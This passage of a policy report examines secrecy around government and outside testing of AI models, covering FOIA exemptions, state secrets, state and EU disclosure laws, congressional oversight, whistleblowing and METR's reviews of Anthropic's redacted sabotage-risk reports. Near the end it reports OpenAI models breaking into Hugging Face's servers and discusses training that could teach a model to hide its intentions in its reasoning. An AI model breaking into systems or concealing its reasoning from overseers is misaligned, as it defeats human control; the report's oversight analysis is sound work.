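**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Customer lists are a standard example, so the exemption is probably the government's best argument for withholding the partners' names. The argument is weaker for any partner that has publicly announced its early access. The exemption also does not obviously cover the rest of the messages,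 such as their dates, the models concerned or the conditions of access. The judge could order the government to black out the names and release the rest.

**Exemption 5** covers internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government invoked the privileges for advice among officials before a decision, communications with the president and close advisers, and legal advice. The draft executive order fits this exemption well because it predates the signed version by nine days and reportedly includes discussion between the cyber director's office and Justice Department lawyers.

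The privilege for advice fits the framework much less well, because it does not normally cover a final policy and an official had described the framework as complete. The government could reply that the framework was still changing, since Forlini (2026) reported that companies met on August 4 to review "the current draft". But showing a draft to companies creates another difficulty. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already submitted joint edits. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal government communications, because the tribes were seeking water for themselves. AI companies have a similar interest when they comment on rules for their own products.

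A 2013 ruling also counts against the claim of presidential privilege. A Washington judge privately read an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development and ordered its release. Officials had circulated the directive widely as a policy to carry out, so it was no longer confidential advice to the president. If the judge in the AI case decides that the framework is also unclassified, the two cases will be closely comparable.

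The government identified the May draft order as its record of the legal authority for both programs. That draft predates GOLD EAGLE and the finished framework, so it cannot show what officials later relied on when they put either program into effect. The index also lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Such a document may not exist, but Protect Democracy can ask the judge to examine how the agencies searched.

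### Unclassified in August, classified in October

The Exemption 1 claim is hard to assess without knowing who classified the framework and when. On August 3, an unnamed official made a remark to Axios about not broadcasting unclassified things, which Protect Democracy took as an acknowledgment that the document was unclassified. In its complaint, the group said it was not seeking any classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds the framework refers to.

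The official's remark probably isn't a waiver. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, a requester who claims that the government has already disclosed a secret must point to an official, documented disclosure of the same specific information. An anonymous remark about a document's status reveals none of its contents, and showing the document to selected companies is not the same as publishing it.

The remark is more useful as evidence against the government's declaration. Judges defer to a declaration only if nothing in the record contradicts it, and a White House official appears to have contradicted this one four days before the request. The judge could ask the government who classified the information, when, at what level, and what harm it expects each passage to cause if released. The letter's odd wording about "grave damage" is another reason to ask.

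If officials had classified part of the document by July 31, the August remark may have been careless or may have referred to the rest of it, and the government should be able to produce a copy with classification markings from that time. If they classified it between July 31 and August 7, the ordinary rules apply, but they would need to explain what had changed. If they classified it after the request arrived, they had to follow the special procedure for documents that someone has already requested. Courts have accepted late classification, and they sometimes let an agency correct a procedural mistake during a lawsuit. A late decision would still raise the suspicion that officials had classified the document to win the case.

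The judge could resolve much of this by reading the seven pages in camera. The D.C. Circuit has encouraged such review when the records are short, the parties disagree about what they contain and the public interest is strong, all of which is true here. A numerical threshold or a description of a secret test would be easy to black out. The reported provisions on timing, access logs and participating offices look much harder to classify, so the letter's weakest claim seems to be that no part of the framework is separable.

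The government has a plausible national-security argument for withholding the partners' names. A foreign intelligence service that could not break into Anthropic or OpenAI might look for a small company with early access to the same model and weaker defenses. The risk would be lower for a partner whose access had ended or whose model was already on sale to the public, so the government should have to explain why it withheld names from June as well as September. According to Bot Mutiny, the index gives the same justification for all 28 messages. A judge who followed the 2025 intelligence-office ruling might demand more detail.

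### The state secrets privilege

Anyone can request records under FOIA. Someone suing the government over something else, such as an injury or a canceled contract, may need secret documents as evidence, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold them. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules for the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge in private. The judge therefore treated negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000 in total.

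The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would reveal military secrets. The judge should examine the claim more closely if the other side badly needs the evidence, but no amount of need can overcome a valid claim. If the danger is clear from the circumstances, the judge should not insist on reading the document. The justices upheld the claim in *Reynolds* without reading the report. They thought the widows could manage without it because the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify. The widows later settled for $170,000.

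The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Loether, a daughter of one of the engineers, found it through the internet. It described an engine fire and revealed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required, but it did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The report would have helped the widows prove negligence. A judge who had read it could at least have asked whether the Air Force could release the passages about the engine.

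The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2003, and it declined. They then sued in a lower court, arguing that the government had deceived the justices. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled against them. Reopening a judgment after half a century required proof of deliberate fraud on the court, and the judges found that the Air Force's original statements could be read as truthful. The officials might have meant only that the report would reveal facts about the bomber and its mission, not that it described the secret equipment. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in 2006.

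The judges in *Herring* decided only that the families had not proved fraud, not that secrecy had been necessary. But the result shows how hard it is to correct an exaggerated secrecy claim later, especially if officials worded it loosely and no judge read the document at the time.

The privilege could matter greatly in AI cases. Suppose a developer's model helps criminals shut down a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital believes the NSA had warned the developer about this weakness in the model. The government is not a party to the case, but it could intervene to keep the NSA's test report out of evidence, and the hospital might then be unable to prove what the developer knew.

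Courts sometimes dismiss an entire case because hearing it could expose secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted 6–5 to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary. Five men had accused the company of helping the CIA fly them to countries where interrogators tortured them. The majority concluded that the company could not defend itself without a serious risk of revealing secrets.

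The privilege would be less of an obstacle to a purely legal challenge. If another customer brought a case like Legion LegalTech's against an export-control letter, a judge could decide whether Congress had authorised the letter without seeing the secret evidence behind it. The customer would have more trouble arguing that officials had exaggerated the danger, because that argument would depend on the secret evidence.

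### What a judge can and cannot order

In a FOIA case, a judge can order a better search, a more detailed index, a production date and the release of improperly withheld records. The judge can also make the government pay a successful requester's legal fees. But if officials properly classified a record, Exemption 1 does not allow the judge to weigh the public benefit of releasing it against the harm, however much outside researchers or legislators need a test result.

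A court also cannot use FOIA to make an agency write something new. It could order the renamed CAISI to release an existing evaluation, but not to resume publishing reports or explain a result in plain language. FOIA covers only agency records, so it does not reach documents that an AI company has kept to itself or the files of the National Security Council, which the D.C. Circuit held in 1996 is not an agency under the Act. If officials moved the drafting of a future framework to the Council, requesters would have to rely on copies that reached other agencies.

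A requester who wins may still have to wait, because courts usually put a disclosure order on hold while the government appeals. Releasing the record sooner would make the appeal pointless. By the time the appeals in Protect Democracy's case ended, officials might have replaced the July framework, and the group would need to file a new request for the new version.

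## What do laws require developers and governments to disclose?

California requires developers to publish some information about the safety of their frontier models, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union requires developers to give such information to its regulator, but leaves publication of safety findings to a voluntary code. All three let developers keep sensitive details from the public, and none requires a government to publish its own test results. In the United States, Congress is better placed than the states or the public to see secret results, but it has to request them.

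### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

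A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it removed. It must also keep the full text for five years, but it doesn't have to send it to anyone.

The duty to explain redactions has limited force because the law requires only summaries. Suppose testers find that a model can help with a difficult step in making a nerve agent. If the developer describes the finding and blacks out the description, it has to explain the redaction, but if it writes a vaguer summary in the first place, it has arguably redacted nothing. The main limit on vagueness is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

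SB 53 also has no procedure for challenging a redaction. The state attorney general could sue a large developer, arguing that an over-redacted report violates the law, and a court could impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the attorney general would first have to suspect that something was wrong and then obtain the unredacted version.

California officials learn somewhat more than the public. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will give the legislature an annual report that combines and anonymises the incidents.

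### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, so it has the same weaknesses. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The two laws differ more on incident reporting and enforcement. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a large developer that breaks the law repeatedly can face penalties of up to $3 million per violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules requiring developers to publish more. It could perhaps use such rules to make developers list the findings they leave out of their summaries.

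### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the office.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a full safety report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time they put it on the market. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information.

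European officials therefore see much more than the public does. Article 78 of the Act requires them to protect trade secrets, national-security interests and classified information. The code lets a company withhold part of the full report from the AI Office if a national-security law that applies to the company requires it to do so. For example, if the NSA classified a finding about an American model, the company could leave that finding out of the AI Office's copy. But the Act also lets the AI Office test models itself, and the United States could not classify the results.

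The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. It would not cover a version of a model built only for an American intelligence agency, but the agency's use of a commercial model would not by itself exempt that model.

| Law | What developers publish | What they may remove | Who gets the full version | If a removal is unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
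| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same | The same | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
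| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety reports where necessary | Under the code, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information | The AI Office, except for what national-security law bars | The Commission can demand documents; breaches of the Act carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

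Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose those fines from August 2, 2026. Breaking the code is not itself a breach of the Act, so a developer might not be fined for removing information from a public summary without justification.

### When a state duty meets a federal secret

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a company does not have to publish classified information to comply with California law. But federal officials cannot create such a conflict merely by calling information sensitive.

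If a company's own testers find a dangerous ability, officials generally can't classify the finding, and the company must include it in its summary. The state law lets the company decide whether to redact details to protect national security. Officials who wanted more secrecy would have to persuade the company or use another power, such as an export-control letter.

If the NSA makes the finding and shares it with a few cleared employees, the company cannot publish it. The state laws might not require publication anyway, because they cover assessments a developer carries out under its own framework. The company might still have to disclose that a government evaluator was involved. If the evaluator's involvement were also classified, the company could leave it out without telling readers that anything was missing.

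California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore use a nondisclosure clause to block publication in California without classifying anything, as long as the agreement counted as a contract. New York's exceptions do not mention federal contracts, so a company there would have to rely on one of the permitted grounds for redaction.

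The redaction clauses in both states apply to documents that developers publish, not to the incident reports they send to officials. If a developer's model broke into a classified network, the developer would still have to report the break-in if it qualified as an incident, but federal law would prevent the developer from including classified details.

Enforcement would also be difficult. If California's attorney general suspected a company of using national security as an excuse to withhold information, the obvious step would be to compare the published report with the original. But the company could show classified passages only to state lawyers with a clearance and a need to know. If the state sued, the federal government could invoke the state secrets privilege. Companies could reduce the problem by keeping classified material in a separate annex, so that the state could read everything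 else.

### What Congress can demand

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, although their staff do. The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but officials could argue that testing a commercial model for cybersecurity purposes is not an intelligence activity. The commerce committees, which would write most AI safety laws, have no comparable guarantee.

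Any of these committees can subpoena documents. If an official refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but prosecutors who work for the president decide whether to bring charges. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can take years. A committee often gets further by threatening to withhold money or block legislation. The Congressional Research Service noted that the June order relied on existing funds, so Congress could attach reporting conditions to any new money for the reviews.

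Congress can also release secrets itself. Each intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified information, and if the president objects, the full House or Senate decides. The Constitution protects individual members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Colleagues can still punish a member who reveals a secret, so relying on individual members is a poor way to publish routine test results.

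The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a legal right to agency records and staff with clearances. At a committee's request, it could examine whether the NSA's benchmark predicts real attacks, or whether reviewers treat companies equally. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The administration could try to block an audit by designating the model tests that way.

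If agencies reported regularly, committees would not have to know what to ask for. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes annual unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It also proposes an unclassified summary for Congress and prompt public notice when a review leads to restrictions. If agencies repeatedly failed to report, the program would need Congress's approval to continue. These demands are modest because none would reveal a test question or a software flaw.

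An expiry date on a law is only useful if lawmakers know what they are renewing. In 2011 Congress renewed the law that the NSA was using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The administration had prepared a classified paper about the program for all members of Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee did not forward the invitation to read it. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. When the law next expired, in 2015, Congress used the deadline to end the NSA's bulk collection.

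Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They will choose the committee chairs and can issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Their oversight plans include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But the president will still control classification, and Democrats will not have enough votes to override a veto on their own.

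### Bills on test disclosure

The most ambitious proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. They later split it into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

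The safety rules are in a separate U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23. Its grounds for redaction are similar to California's, but a developer that removed anything from its safety publications would have to send the full version to the Commerce Department. A developer could also delay publishing its report on a model released only in confidence for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to Commerce at once. This exception would suit the early releases to trusted partners under the White House framework.

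The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess them at least every six months, and publish redacted versions of the assessments. If Commerce, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, Commerce would have 30 days to review it and could read the original privately. A developer that violated the publication rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. These provisions are the clearest remedy for unjustified redactions in any of these texts, but they apply only to companies' own redactions, and nobody would review those the government had demanded.

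The bill would also change how the government could suspend a model, as it effectively did with Fable in June. Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have to send Congress the order and its reasons within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. It would publish final orders, with redactions, but not the provisional orders that precede them, which can last up to 45 days. Other agencies could not restrict a model on the same ground, but officials might avoid these rules by citing a different danger.

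In return, states could no longer set their own rules for disclosing tests for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal law would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require disclosure to Congress but not to the public. Developers of models that the Commerce Department considered risky would have seven days to report certain incidents and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to speed up serious cyberattacks. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and six committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It would have 30 days to tell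 them about supplemental reports, which developers file as they learn more. The bill sets no deadline for passing on other initial reports, and it does not require Commerce to tell the committees' senior minority members. The reports would be exempt from FOIA and state records laws, and the bill does not provide for a public summary, even an anonymised one. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the bill, sponsored by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25.

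Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory classified testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a program in the Energy Department to test advanced models. Developers would have to hand over information such as code, training data and weights when asked, and could not release a model without taking part. The penalty for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would give government testers much better access than the voluntary framework does, but it would also classify more test results. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force a debate about whether it had worked.

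Any of these bills that has not become law when the new Congress meets on January 3 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Who can report a classified danger?

California offers lab employees the clearest protection, as long as the information is not classified. Its SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan included employee protections, according to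 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the FRONTIER Act has none.

None of this allows an employee to give classified information to a state official. Even the phrase "a federal authority" does not make every federal official eligible to receive it. An employee who wants to report a classified danger has to use a federal route, and the available routes depend on the employer:

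- **Staff of CAISI and most other civilian agencies.** The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees can take classified information to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases. They can take it to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods.
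- **Staff and contractors of the NSA.** Under a 1998 law, they can send an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Later laws forbid retaliation, but employees generally cannot enforce them in court.
- **Lab employees working on other federal contracts.** Contractor laws protect reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, the GAO and some other officials, though classified details can still go only to people authorised to receive them. A company that lets the government test its model voluntarily may not count as a contractor, which could leave its employees unprotected.

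The route through the NSA's inspector general covers only urgent concerns that involve an intelligence activity, so a danger in a commercial model might not qualify unless officials had also mishandled it. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. An inspector general had found the complaint urgent and credible, but Justice Department lawyers decided that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern.

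The nondisclosure agreement that people sign to get access to classified information states that it does not override these reporting rights. But no federal whistleblower law protects someone who gives classified information to a journalist.

An engineer who learns in an NSA briefing that her company's model can help people make nerve agents should therefore start with the NSA's inspector general. If her own unclassified tests show the same thing, she could also report those tests to California's attorney general. She would be safer if she had run them before the briefing, because they clearly could not have drawn on it.

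## Who outside the classifying agency can check a secrecy decision?

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a committee of officials from six parts of the government, is the only standing body apart from the courts, Congress and the president that can order an agency to declassify something. The panel has often ruled for openness, but it is too slow to help with AI models that companies replace every few months. Most other reviewers can only give advice, and those who check a company's secrets see only what the company lets them see.

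### Challenges from people with clearances

The 2009 White House order encourages people with authorised access to challenge a classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. The agency must have an impartial official or panel consider the challenge and may not punish the challenger. A challenger who loses can go to the appeals panel, under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges*.

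A cleared engineer at an AI company could use this route to challenge the classification of an NSA finding about the company's model. She would have a great advantage over someone suing under FOIA because she has read the document and can explain which sentence is harmless. But her company might not want her to antagonize an agency that reviews its products.

### Requests from the public

Under mandatory declassification review, anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document and release whatever no longer needs protection. The requester has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. That would be easy for the White House testing framework, because the government has disclosed its title and date, but hard for an NSA test that outsiders don't know exists. The 2009 order exempts material produced by the current president's White House staff from this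 review.

A requester can appeal to the panel after a final refusal. According to ISOO's August 17 notice (2026), a requester can also appeal if the agency gives no initial decision within a year or doesn't answer an internal appeal within 180 days.

The panel will not take an appeal while a federal court case about the same information is pending, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It also refuses if a court or the panel has reviewed access to the information in the past two years. Protect Democracy's lawsuit therefore seems to prevent anyone from appealing to the panel for the testing framework, including people who aren't involved in the suit.

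### The appeals panel

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP, 2023) listed members from the Defense, Justice and State departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Archives and the National Security Council. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the department would have one of six votes on its own decision to classify an NSA test. The panel decides by majority vote, and only the president can reverse its decision.

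Between 1996 and fiscal year 2015 the panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). It released more information from over 1,800 of them, about three-quarters, and declassified 694 in full. That rate can't be applied to all classification decisions, because the appeals aren't a random sample. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers and historians had filed most of the appeals then awaiting review, and they presumably know which refusals are worth contesting. Most of the documents they request are also decades old, and the panel may be much more cautious about a test of an AI model that people still use.

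The panel is active in 2026. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* reports that on August 31 the panel released 38 documents from old Justice Department files, in a case numbered 2008. The panel also upheld the full classification of three documents and two CIA refusals to confirm or deny that records existed.

The appeals panel's main problem is delay. In August, ISOO reported that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. Under the new notice, the panel can send such a case back to the agency, and an agency that did not answer a request for a year then gets another year to make its first decision. Someone who asked the NSA for a test report in December 2026 could still be waiting for that decision in January 2029.

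The same notice could make the panel more useful in AI cases. Agencies must now revise their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings, and the panel's staff will look for appeals that could settle many others. If the panel ruled that a general description of a testing method did not need protection, officials would have to apply that ruling to later tests.

The Public Interest Declassification Board can review records at the request of a congressional committee, and it can recommend but not order their release. Congress created the board in 2000 to advise the president on declassification, and the president and congressional leaders appoint its nine members. The board had made no known recommendation about AI testing by early December 2026.

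### The bird flu papers

None of these procedures apply to research that the government has not classified. This became a problem for the US government in 2011, with two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both projects. By the time officials became alarmed, the journals *Science* and *Nature* had the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference.

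The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to read the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Neither the board nor the government ordered the journals to comply. The editors were willing to consider leaving out the details if the government found a way to give them to scientists who needed them, such as those watching wild viruses for the same mutations, but the government never set up a workable system.

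In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The two teams revised their manuscripts, and Fouchier made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board met again at the end of March and heard a classified briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12–6 to publish Fouchier's with some further clarification. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help someone cause harm and could help with surveillance. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting's organizers had designed the agenda to produce that result. His complaint was hard to dismiss because the NIH both funded the research and ran the board's office.

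The Dutch government had a stronger tool in export controls. It held that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export under European rules on technology with military uses, so Fouchier needed a license. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed a license. In September 2013 a district court ruled against the center, holding that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply, partly because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court annulled that ruling in July 2015 on procedural grounds, because the center had already received the license and could gain nothing more from the case. The appeals court did not decide whether publication needed a license.

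The biosecurity board was much faster than the appeals panel, and its members could judge the science. But the board gave its first advice before anyone had worked out how to share the withheld details. An AI evaluator who wants to withhold an attack method would face the same problem.

### A model for deciding about software flaws

When a US agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret for spying and police work. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017. AI testers will often face the same choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret.

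The agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If they disagree, their experts have another seven to reach a consensus. A board then decides, by majority vote if necessary. It includes the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the Commerce, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, which have more reason to defend businesses and networks. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials. Every year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

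The published criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. A sensible estimate of the harm from publication would use similar factors. Because the criteria are public, outsiders can debate them without knowing about any particular flaw, which they can't do with the AI testing framework.

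The process has serious gaps. Every voter is a government official, and a flaw can escape review if an agency obtained it under a nondisclosure agreement. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone and said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. AI developers share their models with the government under nondisclosure terms, so officials copying the process would need to remove that exception. The public also has little evidence of how the board weighs disclosure against secrecy. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but did not report how many it kept secret. A board that handles a few dozen flaws a year would also need many more staff to review the flaws AI models can find.

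### METR and Anthropic's redactions

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has done the most detailed public checks of what an AI company removes from its safety reports. These removals are commercial secrecy, and METR's reviewers did not need security clearances to check them.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had both the full report and the version Anthropic planned to publish. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR examined:

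- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether the stated reasons were accurate;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified on balance. One of them covered how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR asked Anthropic to summarise that redaction, and Anthropic added a description to the public version.

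The reviewers' questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. The company had told them that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same tests to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, four for "intellectual property protection" and one for public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. METR concluded that revealing the five passages would not have added much to the public's understanding of the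 risk.

The redactions were far more important in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is similar to the index an agency files in a FOIA case.

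METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

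### When the developer chooses the reviewer

These reviews are good evidence about the passages a company has blacked out, because the reviewers read them, but weaker evidence that the full report was complete. A company could hide a bad result from the public by leaving it out of both the full and public versions. In March METR did not assess whether information it had learned privately should have been in the report. In 2025 it interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers, and it could not directly verify the computing estimates.

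The company also decides whether there will be a review. In the pilot study of four developers described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could withdraw at any point. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but its research depends on developers giving it access to models and free use of them. A reviewer in that position might soften a criticism to be invited back.

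There is some evidence of this pressure. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they acknowledged that they feared deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. They stood by their findings, but readers can't tell what a less worried reviewer would have written.

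METR has nonetheless published criticism that its hosts would have preferred to avoid. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in part of an earlier Anthropic report inadequate, and the November finding was worse for the company. An adverse finding from a dependent reviewer is quite persuasive, and more so than a favorable one, because the reviewer had something to lose by publishing it.

The terms of access have improved. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR staff access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. That access excluded model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material. Anthropic could veto METR's March review. It can no longer veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without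 revealing what they cover. Newer evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Who pays the evaluator is a separate problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would help only if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

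Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that the science of whether AI could escape human control is too immature for outsiders to rely on a reviewer's private judgment. An accountant can certify a company's books because the profession agrees on how to read them, but AI evaluators have no such standards. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence it saw in November had several plausible interpretations. On this view, even a fully independent reviewer can't replace publication. This seems right for disputes over how to interpret evidence, but less so for simple questions, such as whether a blacked-out passage contains an attack method.

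### Cleared independent evaluators

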